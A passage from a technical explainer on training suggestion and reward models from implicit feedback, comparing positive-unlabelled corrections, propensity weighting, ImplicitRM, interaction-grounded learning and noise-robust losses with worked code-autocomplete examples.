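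A network with enough parameters can memorise which individual suggestions users accepted and so avoid that counterweight. Suppose one network scores all 400 wanted suggestions at 0.999 and all 600 unwanted ones at 0.001. Its total corrected loss is about 1. Another network scores the 240 accepted suggestions at 0.999 and all 760 silently rejected ones at 0.001. The second network wrongly scores all 160 false rejections as unwanted, yet its total loss is about −1,104, so training would strongly favour it.

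Kiryo and colleagues stop this by using the fact that the expression in square brackets estimates the negative loss on unwanted suggestions. An average of ordinary losses can't be below zero, so a negative value is a sign of overfitting. They replace the bracket with zero whenever it becomes negative:

$$\text{risk}_{\text{nn}}=\pi\,\operatorname{mean}_{\text{accepted}}(L_1)+\max\!\Big\{0,\ \operatorname{mean}_{\text{all shown}}(L_0)-\pi\,\operatorname{mean}_{\text{accepted}}(L_0)\Big\}$$

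In practice, the training program calculates the bracketed term for each small batch of examples. If it is below zero, or below a small tolerance, the program takes a step that raises it again, which partly undoes the memorisation.

The limit at zero doesn't identify which silent rejections were false. In the example, the memorising network would have a total loss of about 0.4 under the new formula, still less than the accurate network's 1. But pushing the bracket further below zero no longer reduces the loss, and the reversed steps move the network away from that region. An engineer may still need to stop training early or use a smaller model.

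Kiryo and colleagues showed the problem by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. Under the original risk, the training loss fell below zero while the loss on new images rose. The non-negative version ended with the lowest loss on new images, below that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 true negatives. With a simple linear model, the two versions gave identical results because the bracket never became negative. Researchers still build on the non-negative risk. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), for example, adapts it to data in which positives are rare.

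An engineer can also avoid negative weights by giving up accurate probabilities. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting each accept by 1 − c/2 and each silent rejection by c/2 puts the dividing line between wanted and unwanted suggestions in the right place. At c = 0.6, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. A suggestion with q = 0.5 then correctly scores 0.5, but one with q = 0.8 scores 0.68.

### How to estimate c

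All of these corrections need a value for c or π. The totals in the log give only the product of the two, which is the acceptance rate, so finding one gives the other. If an audit of randomly chosen suggestions finds that users wanted 40% of them, and the acceptance rate is 24%, then c is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6.

A small audit gives only a rough estimate of c. With 100 suggestions, the 95% margin of error around 40% is nearly ten percentage points, so c could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.79. With 1,000 suggestions, the range narrows to about 0.56 to 0.65. The programmers themselves are the best auditors. The editor could pick a few ignored suggestions at random, show them again at the end of a session and ask whether the programmer would have wanted each one when it first appeared. If the answer is yes for 21% of them, the 760 silent rejections contain about 160 wanted suggestions, and c is again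 240/400. The sample needs to be random, so answers from volunteers, such as those collected by Microsoft's tool for recording expected edits, would not be enough.

An engineer could also estimate c from suggestions that were almost certainly right, because the acceptance rate is c in any group where every suggestion is wanted. One such group is suggestions whose text ended up in the file, whether the programmer pressed Tab or typed it out, and the estimate is the share that came from Tab. This probably overestimates c, because pressing Tab puts the exact text in the file, whereas a programmer who missed a good suggestion may write something equivalent that doesn't match.

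Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the model's scores for accepted examples held out of training. In a synthetic test with a true value of 0.2, they obtained 0.193 from only 20 such examples. The method assumes that any example resembling an accepted one is certain to be positive. That may be reasonable for proteins, which either belong in a collection or do not, but it is less reasonable for code, because two programmers can see the same suggestion in the same context and want different things. In the worked example, where every suggestion has q = 0.4, accepted suggestions would have an average score of 0.24. The method would therefore estimate c as 0.24 instead of 0.6, and q as 1 instead of 0.4, which would mean that users wanted every suggestion.

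### What happens if the estimate is wrong

An error in c multiplies every corrected score by the same factor. The table shows the effect in the worked example, where the true value of c is 0.6. The last column gives the true preference of a suggestion whose corrected score is 0.5.

| Assumed c | Estimated number wanted, out of 1,000 | True q when the corrected score is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 600 | 0.33 |
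| 0.5 | 480 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 (no correction) | 240 | 0.83 |

Setting c too low makes suggestions look better than they are and pushes some corrected values past 1. Setting it too high makes suggestions look worse. If the engineer assumes c is 0.5, for example, a suggestion with a true q of 0.9 gets a corrected value of 1.08. In the loss of Natarajan and colleagues, the total weight on that suggestion's negative loss then falls below zero, so training pushes its score towards 1 indefinitely.

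Experiments suggest that yes-or-no decisions can stay accurate when the assumed rates are moderately wrong. Natarajan and colleagues tested noise rates that were off by up to 0.4 and found that accuracy usually changed little. Kiryo and colleagues tested values of π up to 20% too low or too high. On the digit task, larger errors did more harm, and underestimates were worse than overestimates. On CIFAR-10, an image dataset, a value 20% too high gave the best result. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a higher π moves the non-negative loss further from the version that overfits, which may outweigh the added bias. In the worked example, a π that is 20% too high is 0.48, which is equivalent to assuming c = 0.5.

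These tests suggest that most examples fall on the correct side of the classification threshold, but they don't show that the scores remain accurate as probabilities. The difference between 0.40 and 0.48 would affect a system that weighs the chance that a user wants a suggestion against the disruption of interrupting them more than it would affect a classifier.

### The correction changes the level of scores, not their order

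When c is constant, acceptance rates already rank suggestions in order of true preference, and dividing every score by the same number does not change that ranking. An editor that generates several completions and shows the highest-scoring one would therefore show the same one with or without the correction, so there would be no need to estimate c.

Knowing c matters when a score's absolute value matters, such as when the editor should show a suggestion only if at least half of users would want it. Even then, the engineer can lower the display threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 without changing the model. An engineer who chooses the threshold by trying several values and measuring the results may not need c.

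In practice, the corrected losses can produce a different ranking from the divided scores, because they change how a model learns from limited data. The difference was tiny in Elkan and Noto's protein test, where the probability that a classifier ranked a random positive above a random negative was 0.9895 with division, 0.9899 with weighted copies and 0.9912 with the true labels.

Wang, Yang and colleagues took three datasets of rated chatbot answers, hid some of the positive ratings to imitate missing feedback, and trained reward models on what remained. On one dataset, HelpSteer, the model trained with ordinary cross-entropy had an R² of 0.12, meaning that its scores accounted for 12% of the variation in the true labels. Training with the unbiased positive-unlabelled risk raised R² to 0.26, and the non-negative version raised it to 0.28. R² penalises scores that are uniformly too low, so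 part of this improvement could come from raising the overall level of the scores. The gain in R² therefore does not establish how much better the corrected models were at choosing between two answers.

A constant correction also can't fix a ranking distorted by differences in attention. In the earlier example, dividing both acceptance rates by 0.6 gives 0.67 for the one-line completion and 0.47 for the ten-line function, so the completion still ranks first even though users would want the function more often.

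## Correcting the loss when some suggestions are more likely to be ignored than others

A fast typist may never look at a suggestion that a slower colleague would read and accept. The response probability c(x) also depends on the task, the suggestion's length and the delay before it appears. In the 2022 Copilot study, programmers accepted suggestions more often just after checking an earlier one than just after writing code, and attention probably explains part of that difference. Wang and colleagues give the example of chatbot users, who often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a reply in an open-ended conversation, however much they like it.

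A constant c does not change the ranking, but a c that varies between suggestions can rank the worse one first, as with the one-line completion and the ten-line function from the earlier example. The table assumes the editor shows each kind of suggestion 1,000 times.

| | One-line completion | Ten-line function |
|---|---|---|
| True preference, q | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Response probability, c | 0.8 | 0.4 |
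| Accepts | 400 | 280 |
| Accepts divided by c | 500 | 700 |

A model trained on the raw labels will rank the one-line completion higher, and more data will increase its confidence in that ranking. Dividing each count by its own c corrects the ranking, but the engineer has to know both values of c.

### Weighting accepts by their response probability

Statisticians call this method inverse-propensity weighting, and first used it to draw causal conclusions from data collected without an experiment. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) applied it to clicks on search results, where people look at the top result much more often than the tenth. If only 10% of users look at the tenth result, each click there represents about ten users who would have found it relevant, nine of whom never saw it, so the click gets a weight of 10. In general,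 if users look at a result with probability c, each click on it gets a weight of 1/c. A relevant result then counts 1/c times with probability c, which averages out to once.

Joachims and colleagues trained their model to place relevant results as near the top as possible. That objective needs only the clicked results, so they didn't have to decide what a missing click meant. Training a model that scores one suggestion at a time does require that decision, because a loss computed only on accepted suggestions would be lowest if the model scored every suggestion 1.

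Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) derived a version for single items in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*. It replaces c with c(x) in the corrected loss from the previous section, so an accept counts as 1/c(x) positives and 1 − 1/c(x) negatives. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) had already reached the same formula for positive-unlabelled learning in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. An accept of the one-line completion counts as 1.25 positives and −0.25 negatives, and an accept of the ten-line function counts as 2.5 positives and −1.5 negatives. The function's 280 accepts contribute 700 positives and −420 negatives. Adding its 720 silent rejections brings the negatives to 300, the number of times users did not want the function.

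Joachims and colleagues first tested their method on simulated clicks, a third of which were on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted model approached the performance of one trained on complete manual ratings, while the unweighted model hardly improved. They then trained a ranker on 21 days of real clicks from a search engine for scientific articles. In a live comparison, it significantly outperformed the site's hand-tuned ranker.

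Saito and colleagues used ratings from a music service that had also asked users to rate randomly chosen songs, which gave them a test set free of popularity effects. Their method improved a standard measure of the top five recommendations by 20.4% over an earlier method that modelled exposure. They had no direct measurement of how likely each user was to encounter each song, so they estimated it as the square root of the song's popularity relative to the most popular song.

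Popularity is a risky substitute for exposure, since people also play songs because they like them. Using it would also fail on the two code suggestions. The one-line completion has the higher acceptance rate, so its estimated c would be 1, and the function's would be the square root of 0.28/0.40, or 0.84. The corrected scores would be 0.40 for the completion and 0.33 for the function, still in the wrong order.

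### When the response probability is small

Saito and colleagues also calculated how much the weighted loss varies by chance. With L₁ and L₀ again standing for the ordinary positive and negative losses, the variance for one suggestion is

$$q(x)\left(\frac{1}{c(x)}-q(x)\right)\big(L_1(s)-L_0(s)\big)^2$$

For a suggestion with q = 0.7, the factor before the squared term is 0.21 when c is 1, 1.26 when c is 0.4, and 13.5 when c is 0.05. Estimating the average loss as precisely as with clean labels would therefore take 6 times as much data at c = 0.4 and 64 times as much at c = 0.05. At c = 0.05, each accept counts as 20 positives and −19 negatives, so a few careless presses of Tab can outweigh hundreds of other examples.

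The usual way to reduce the variance is clipping, which sets a minimum value for c. Suppose the true c is 0.05 and the engineer sets the minimum at 0.1. Out of 1,000 suggestions with q = 0.7, users accept 35, which count as 350 wanted suggestions instead of the correct 700. Clipping also cuts the variance to a quarter of its unclipped value. In the simulated search data, the unweighted model performed better than the weighted one when clicks were few, and clipping improved the weighted model's results.

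Overestimating a small c does less damage than underestimating it. If the engineer assumes 0.8 for the ten-line function instead of 0.4, its accepts count as 350 wanted suggestions, which is too few but still closer to the correct 700 than the raw count of 280 is. If the engineer assumes 0.2, they count as 1,400 wanted suggestions out of only 1,000. Joachims and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they deliberately gave their model wrong values.

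Doubly robust estimation tries to reduce the dependence on c by adding a second model that guesses the loss on each example. Write e for the true loss, ê for the guess, and o for whether the system learned the user's opinion (1 if it did, 0 if not). The estimate for one example is

$$\hat e(x)+\frac{o}{c(x)}\,\big(e(x)-\hat e(x)\big)$$

The corrected loss is right on average if either the guesses or c is accurate. When the guesses are right, the correction averages zero even if c is wrong, and when c is right, the correction cancels the errors in the guesses on average.

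The method suits star ratings, because a website records which films a user has rated. A completion log doesn't record o for silent rejections, because a programmer who read the suggestion and disliked it leaves the same entry as one who never looked. When Wang and colleagues tried doubly robust estimation on simulated feedback, they had to treat all missing feedback as negative. On the HelpSteer dataset, the method's R² was 0.09, compared with 0.12 for ordinary cross-entropy. It also did worse than cross-entropy on one of the other two datasets.

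### How ImplicitRM estimates both probabilities

Wang and colleagues' own method, ImplicitRM, learns c(x) and q(x) together from the log. They designed it for chatbots, where the feedback might be copying an answer, and they model feedback as preference times action:

$$y = y^{*}\,t$$

Here y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and t is 1 if the user can act on that opinion. For autocomplete, t = 1 would roughly mean that the programmer reads the suggestion and would press Tab if they wanted it. The method assumes that y* and t are independent for a given suggestion, so the probability that t is 1 corresponds to c(x).

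The two hidden variables divide suggestions into four groups. The table gives the expected numbers for the two kinds of suggestion.

| Group | Log entry | One-line completion | Ten-line function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted, user acts | Accept | 400 | 280 |
| Unwanted, user acts | Silent rejection | 400 | 120 |
| Wanted, user doesn't act | Silent rejection | 100 | 420 |
| Unwanted, user doesn't act | Silent rejection | 100 | 180 |

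Users wanted the one-line completion in 100 of its 600 silent rejections (17%) and the function in 420 of its 720 silent rejections (58%). A silent rejection should therefore count much less against the function than against the one-line completion.

ImplicitRM does not know these numbers, so it estimates them from its current values of q and c. For a silent rejection, the probability w that the user wanted the suggestion and the probability a that the user was in a position to act are

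$$w=\frac{q(1-c)}{1-qc}\qquad\qquad a=\frac{c(1-q)}{1-qc}$$

The formula for w is the weight that Elkan and Noto used, with c now free to vary. (Wang and colleagues also add a small constant to the numerators and denominators.) Training then repeats these steps:

1. A language model whose parameters stay fixed converts the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers.
2. Two small neural networks read that list. One outputs an estimate of q and the other an estimate of c.
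3. The program calculates w and a for every example without feedback in the current batch.
4. The preference network takes one training step with binary cross-entropy, using a label of 1 for positive feedback and w for missing feedback. The action network does the same with labels of 1 and a.

In the fourth step, the program treats w and a as constants, so the networks can't lower their losses by changing the labels directly. The updated networks then calculate new values of w and a for the next batch.

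Bekker and colleagues had proposed a similar alternating method in 2018, with the same formula for w. They trained the response model differently, weighting each example by the estimated probability that it was positive. This weighting fits the definition of c(x), which concerns only suggestions that users want.

### Test results on simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on the simulated feedback described in the previous section, not on real user logs. They made this feedback by hiding some of the positive ratings in three datasets of chatbot answers. An answer counted as good or bad depending on which side of the dataset's median its rating fell. HelpSteer supplied helpfulness ratings, UltraFeedback supplied overall scores from the language model GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF supplied ratings of how severe an answer's potential harm was. The researchers kept the true labels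 in the test sets.

| R² on the test set | Ordinary cross-entropy | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM improves greatly on ordinary cross-entropy, but it leads the best rival method by only 0.03 to 0.05. On HelpSteer, that rival was the non-negative loss of Kiryo and colleagues, which assumes a constant c. On every dataset, at least one rival had a lower mean absolute error than ImplicitRM. The HelpSteer result is also inconsistent, since the reported root-mean-square error of 0.292 would imply an R² of about 0.61 on the same test labels.

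A larger problem is that the chance of feedback in the simulation depended only on whether an answer was good, not on other properties such as its length or topic. This made c constant among wanted answers, so the tests contained none of the variation that ImplicitRM is meant to correct. The tests do show that the method can handle false rejections, but they provide little evidence about whether it would rank the ten-line function above the one-line completion.

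The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. One variant treated every example without feedback as unwanted, and another stopped training the action network. R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.787 to 0.685 for one variant and 0.646 for the other, but the paper's text and results table assign these two scores to opposite variants. Wang and colleagues take the drop from freezing the action network as evidence that response probabilities vary between examples, but the drop may have occurred because the untrained network supplied a bad value of c.

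The other variant is also hard to interpret. If no silently rejected suggestion can have been wanted, w is always 0, and the preference loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. The variant should then have scored about 0.554 on PKU-SafeRLHF, well below either reported figure. Differences in tuning might explain the gap.

ImplicitRM helped most when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 higher than that of ordinary cross-entropy when 10% of good answers received feedback, and about 0.1 higher when 90% did. It also improved R² with five other underlying language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

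Finally, Wang and colleagues used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two chatbots by reinforcement learning. Another language model then judged whether the chatbots' answers to harmful requests were safe. On a set of requests called HarmBench, one of the chatbots, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 84% for safety with the ordinary reward model, 91% with the best rival method and 93% with ImplicitRM. On a second set, WildGuardMix, it scored 77%, 84% and 88%. The judge counted any refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored 100%. These tests support the claim that a better reward model produced safer answers, but they don't measure whether the answers became more or less useful.

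### In what sense the loss is unbiased

Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased, meaning it equals, on average, the loss that the true labels would give. The proof assumes that the estimated group probabilities are correct, but calculating them correctly requires the true q(x) and c(x), which the two networks are supposed to learn. So the theorem shows that a correct solution would be consistent with the loss, but not that training will find it.

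Bekker and colleagues had warned about this kind of loss. If a model calculates the label w from its own estimate of q, it can reach zero loss by scoring every suggestion at 1, because w is then also 1 for every silent rejection and all the labels match the scores. The action network can still fit the log by learning the acceptance rate. At the opposite extreme, the action network outputs 1 everywhere and the preference network learns the acceptance rate, which reproduces the uncorrected model.

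Many solutions between these extremes fit equally well, because the log reveals only the product c(x)q(x). Here are two for the earlier example:

| | One-line completion | Ten-line function |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| First solution | q = 0.5, c = 0.8 | q = 0.7, c = 0.4 |
| Second solution | q = 0.8, c = 0.5 | q = 0.4, c = 0.7 |

The second solution swaps the two numbers in each column, which reverses the ranking. In the first solution, users prefer the function but often overlook it, while in the second they prefer the one-line completion but read it less often than the function.

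ImplicitRM's losses can't distinguish these solutions. The two networks have the same design, read the same input and receive a label of 1 for every accept, and swapping them leaves all the formulas unchanged. Suppose the current estimates for a suggestion are q = 0.6 and c = 0.5, and users accept it 30% of the time. A silent rejection then gets labels of w = 0.43 and a = 0.29. Averaged over accepts and silent rejections, the labels are 0.6 and 0.5, which match the current estimates, so training doesn't change them. Training would also leave estimates of q = 0.5 and c = 0.6 unchanged.

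The good test results must therefore depend partly on things other than the loss, such as the networks' starting values, the choice of settings or when training stopped. An engineer using real logs would have no true labels for checking whether the networks had learned the wrong solution.

This problem also appears in practice. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) describes an attempt to jointly estimate each result's relevance and its chance of being seen, using clicks from a real search engine. The estimated chance of being seen did not fall steadily from the first result to the tenth, as expected. The paper suggests that other influences on clicks, such as how a result was presented and deliberate abuse, may have distorted the estimates. It instead used fixed weights calculated from the click rate at each position, ranging from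 1 for the top result to 2.51 for the tenth.

### Information that could separate attention from preference

The engineer needs information or assumptions beyond the ordinary log. Bekker and colleagues propose letting the response probability c depend on fewer features than preference does. For example, an engineer might assume that typing speed affects whether a programmer notices a suggestion but not whether they would want it. If c depends only on typing speed, it is constant within each speed band, so the engineer can apply the methods from the previous section to each band separately.

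Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, work out when this kind of assumption is enough to recover the relevance of search results from clicks. They assume that relevance depends on the result and that the chance of being seen depends only on display conditions, such as position. In a graph of the data, each display condition is a dot, and a line joins two dots whenever the same result has appeared under both conditions. The clicks determine relevance, up to a common factor, only if every dot can be reached from every other along the lines.

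In an editor, the display conditions might be "shown after a pause" and "shown during typing". If functions appear only after pauses and one-line completions appear only during typing, an engineer can't use the log to separate the effect of the pause from the appeal of the function. Showing some of the same functions under both conditions would connect the conditions and help separate these effects. Chen and colleagues found unconnected conditions in a real search dataset. They also showed that tracking more conditions makes the problem more likely, so giving the attention model dozens of features may make the results less trustworthy.

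A system can create the missing connections by randomising what it does. For a week, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top search result with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions. Only a result's position changed, so the change in its click rate measured the change in attention. An editor could similarly choose at random whether to show a finished suggestion immediately or half a second later. If programmers accepted the same functions 14% of the time without the delay and 28% with it, the delay would have doubled c, provided it didn't also change whether they wanted the functions.

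Randomising the timing still can't correct the comparison between one-line and ten-line suggestions. Length may affect both whether users read a suggestion and whether they want it, and a delay doesn't change the length. If users are half as likely to read long suggestions as short ones at every delay, the log will look the same as if they wanted long ones half as often.

Explicit labels can settle this if the editor runs the end-of-session audit described earlier and keeps separate totals for each length. If programmers say they would have wanted 17% of the ignored one-line completions and 58% of the ignored functions, the engineer can add those suggestions to the accepted ones and recover c = 0.8 for one-line completions and c = 0.4 for functions. A few hundred answers for each kind would give usable estimates, but asking about every combination of length, task and person would quickly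 become impractical.

### Interaction-grounded learning

Another line of research makes assumptions about random choices instead of attention. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) consider a system that acts, observes a reaction, and must infer which reactions indicate success. One of their examples is a prosthetic arm learning to interpret its user's signals. For autocomplete, the action would be the choice of suggestion, and the reaction could include pressing Tab or Escape, continuing to type, and the time before the next keystroke.

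The system learns two things together: a rule for choosing actions, and a decoder that converts reactions into estimated rewards. It looks for the pair that most increases the decoded reward compared with choosing at random. Write V for the true success rate of the learned rule, V₀ for that of random choice, and D for the decoder's average output after successes minus its average output after failures. The quantity to maximise equals

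$$(V-V_0)\,D$$

This product could also be large if both factors were negative, with a decoder that labels failures as successes and a rule that selects suggestions likely to fail. The method excludes that outcome by assuming that random actions usually fail. Suppose users want 10% of random suggestions and 60% of the best ones, and accept 60% of those they want. Treating accepted suggestions as successes gives (0.6 − 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.30. Treating ignored suggestions as successes and showing only unwanted ones gives (0 − 0.1) × (−0.6) = 0.06, so the correct interpretation scores higher. If users wanted 60% of random suggestions and 90% of the best, the correct interpretation would score 0.18 and the reversed one 0.36, and the system would learn to show unwanted suggestions.

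Xie and colleagues also assume that the reaction depends only on whether the action succeeded. For accepts and silent rejections, this is the constant-c assumption again, under which a wanted one-line completion and a wanted ten-line function have the same chance of being accepted. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) later relaxed this assumption by letting the reaction also depend on the action, which could include the length of a suggestion, but not on the situation in which the system acts.

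*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) instead lets users express satisfaction in different ways. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first performance guarantee for this version. Its system shows random choices for a while and trains a model to guess, from the situation and the user's reaction, which choice it had shown. If only one of ten suggestions is good, a pleased reaction points to that suggestion, while a displeased reaction leaves the other nine equally likely. A confident guess therefore suggests that the user was pleased. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with several steps and a reward at the end.

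This version would allow c to vary between programmers and between moments, but not between two suggestions the editor might show at the same moment. The guarantee also requires that the situation and the reaction together be enough to determine whether the user was satisfied. That may be realistic for someone who frowns at a robot, but a programmer who never looks at the grey text reacts the same way to good and bad suggestions. Collecting the data would also mean showing people random suggestions, most of which, by the method's assumption, they wouldn't want.

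## Loss shaping and loss thresholds for doubtful labels

Without an audit or randomised displays, an engineer may have no reliable estimate of c for any kind of suggestion. Training can still allow for false rejections by giving doubtful labels less influence than certain ones. This is easier than an exact noise correction because it requires only one or two settings, but each setting depends on a guess about how many silent rejections are false.

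The methods are easiest to compare by how strongly a silent rejection lowers a suggestion's score. A neural network computes a raw score z and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to z, and training moves z in the opposite direction. Under binary cross-entropy, a silent rejection has a gradient of s and an accept has a gradient of −(1 − s). A silent rejection therefore lowers z most strongly for suggestions the model scores highly, which are also the ones users are most likely to have wanted.

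### Giving silent rejections less weight

The simplest change is to multiply the loss on each silent rejection by a weight w below 1, while accepts and explicit rejections keep a weight of 1. Hu, Koren and Volinsky used weights of this kind for television, with a low weight for shows a person had not watched and a higher one for shows they had. The gradient on a silent rejection falls from s to ws. If nobody presses Escape, the average loss for a suggestion with accept probability p is lowest at

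$$s=\frac{p}{p+w(1-p)}$$

In the worked example, p is 0.24, and a weight of 0.3 gives a score of 0.51, which is higher than the true preference of 0.4. The correct weight is (c − p)/(1 − p), or 0.47 here, so finding it requires knowing c. The correct weight also depends on p. With c = 0.6, it is 0.57 for a suggestion that 10% of users want and 0.13 for one that 90% want, so no single weight is right for both.

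A constant weight w multiplies the odds of every suggestion, s/(1 − s), by 1/w, so it doesn't change the ranking. Dividing by a constant c also preserves it.

Weights are more useful when they reflect differences in the evidence. Suppose users accept two suggestions equally often, 24% of the time, but press Escape on 10% of displays of the first and 2% of displays of the second. With a weight of 1 for Escape and 0.3 for silence, the first scores 0.45 and the second 0.50, because users explicitly dismissed the first more often. These weights can also introduce bias. Vim users press Escape for other reasons, so the model may learn to give low scores to suggestions for whatever they are working on.

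The method fails if w is close to 0, because a loss that depends almost entirely on accepts favours scoring everything close to 1.

### Soft targets

An engineer can instead keep the full weight and change the label. A soft target is a label between 0 and 1. If silent rejections get a target of t, the loss on each one is

$$-\,t\log s-(1-t)\log(1-s)$$

and its gradient is s − t. The push downwards stops when the score reaches t, and a silent rejection raises a score that is already lower than t.

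The right target in the worked example is 0.21, the share of silently rejected suggestions that users wanted. This target gives the same loss as Elkan and Noto's weighted copies. Cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the average label, which is now the true preference of 0.4.

A single target is correct only on average. The lowest score it can produce is t, so a suggestion that nobody ever accepts, such as one that calls a nonexistent function, will still score 0.21. The table compares the two methods when c is 0.6 and the engineer has set each one to be correct for a suggestion with q = 0.4.

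| True preference | Accept probability | Score with w = 0.47 | Score with t = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The soft target and weighting both keep the ranking but underestimate the best suggestions. The soft target also greatly overestimates the worst, so weighting is safer if the log contains many useless suggestions.

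Using different targets for different groups can correct a ranking. In the earlier example, users wanted 17% of the ignored one-line completions and 58% of the ignored ten-line functions. Using 0.17 and 0.58 as targets makes the average labels 0.5 for the completions and 0.7 for the functions, so the functions rank first. Setting these targets requires a source of data, such as an end-of-session audit. The label w in ImplicitRM is also a soft target, but the model calculates it from its own estimates.

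Search engineers face a similar choice about results that nobody clicked. In *Implicit Preference Labels for Learning Highly Selective Personalized Rankers*, Bennett, Shokouhi and Caruana (2015) studied rankers that adapt search results to each user. Rankers trained to treat all unclicked results as equally irrelevant often changed the order for no measurable gain. When they added a prior preference among the unclicked results, the new rankers kept 85–95% of the improvement while reordering far fewer searches. An autocomplete engineer could give a higher training target to ignored suggestions that the language model was confident in, although the model can be confident and still wrong.

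### Limiting the influence of one label

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one false rejection of a suggestion scored 0.999 costs as much as 66 rejections of suggestions scored 0.1. A bounded loss sets a maximum. Mean absolute error, which is s for a silent rejection and 1 − s for an accept, never exceeds 1. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, note that this loss tolerates label errors but can train deep networks poorly on difficult data. They propose a family of losses between absolute error and cross-entropy. For a silent rejection, with an exponent k between 0 and 1, the loss is

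$$R_k(s)=\frac{1-(1-s)^k}{k}$$

If a model gives an ignored suggestion a probability s of being accepted, the generalized cross-entropy loss for treating it as a rejection is (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)/k. This loss approaches cross-entropy as k approaches 0, and equals absolute error at k = 1. Its gradient with respect to the model's logit is s(1 − s)ᵏ. With k = 0.7, an ignored suggestion scored 0.9 has a gradient of 0.18, compared with 0.9 under cross-entropy, and the loss can't exceed 1.43.

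Zhang and Sabuncu tested their losses on image datasets with artificial label errors. A completion log is a harder case, because accepts are usually a minority even for a good suggestion. If the engineer applies the bounded loss to both labels, the lowest average loss is at

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(1-k)}$$

With p = 0.24 and k = 0.7, the score is 0.02. The loss treats the accepts as errors and moves the score further from the true preference than plain cross-entropy, which gives 0.24. Using the bounded loss only for silent rejections, and cross-entropy for accepts, avoids this but improves the score only slightly, to 0.29. Researchers are still developing this family of losses, for example in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026).

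A hinge loss limits the push on suggestions whose scores are already low. It uses the raw score z and a margin m:

$$\text{silent rejection: }\max(0,\ z+m)\qquad \text{accept: }\max(0,\ 1-z)$$

The gradient on a silent rejection is 1 while z is above −m and 0 below it. An explicit rejection gets a larger margin, so it keeps lowering the score after silent rejections stop. With a margin of 0.5 for silent rejections and 2 for explicit ones, silent rejections stop lowering the score when s reaches 0.38, and explicit ones stop when s reaches 0.12.

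With the hinge, a false rejection still lowers a score of 0.9 at full strength, even though high-scoring suggestions most need protection. The hinge can also destroy the ranking. If users accept a suggestion less than half the time, silent and explicit rejections together outweigh accepts until z reaches −0.5. Silent rejections then have no effect, and z stays there unless users press Escape more often than they accept. The one-line completion with a 40% acceptance rate and the function with a 28% rate would both end up at −0.5. A gentler version uses ordinary cross-entropy but ignores silent rejections once the score is below 0.1, so only suggestions with acceptance rates under 10% end up tied.

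### Ignoring labels with a large loss

A loss threshold excludes training examples whose loss is too high, on the assumption that a label to which the model gives a very low probability is likely to be wrong. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, developed this idea for false positives, such as a click on a news story that the reader closes at once. They trained a neural recommender on clicks from a Norwegian news site and counted a click as false if the reader stayed for less than 10 seconds. Early in training, false clicks had a higher average loss than genuine ones. By the end, the losses were similar because the network had memorised both.

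Their truncated loss ignores a click if its cross-entropy exceeds a threshold τ:

$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } y=1 \text{ and } -\log s>\tau\\ \text{cross-entropy} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Losses fall as training proceeds, so a fixed threshold would soon stop catching anything. The program instead sets the share of examples to discard, and the threshold follows from that. After T training steps the share is

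$$\varepsilon(T)=\min(\alpha T,\ \varepsilon_{\max})$$

It starts at zero and rises at a steady rate α until it reaches a cap. In tests with one recommender, a cap between 10% and 30% worked best, and performance fell sharply above 40%.

Their reweighted loss keeps every example but multiplies the loss on a click by s^β and the loss on a non-click by (1 − s)^β. Training treats this weight as a constant, so the gradient on a non-click is s(1 − s)^β, the same as for generalised cross-entropy with k = β. The best values of β were between 0.15 and 0.3, so the weighting was mild. The researchers suggested that the weight on non-clicks might help with false negatives, but left that for later work.

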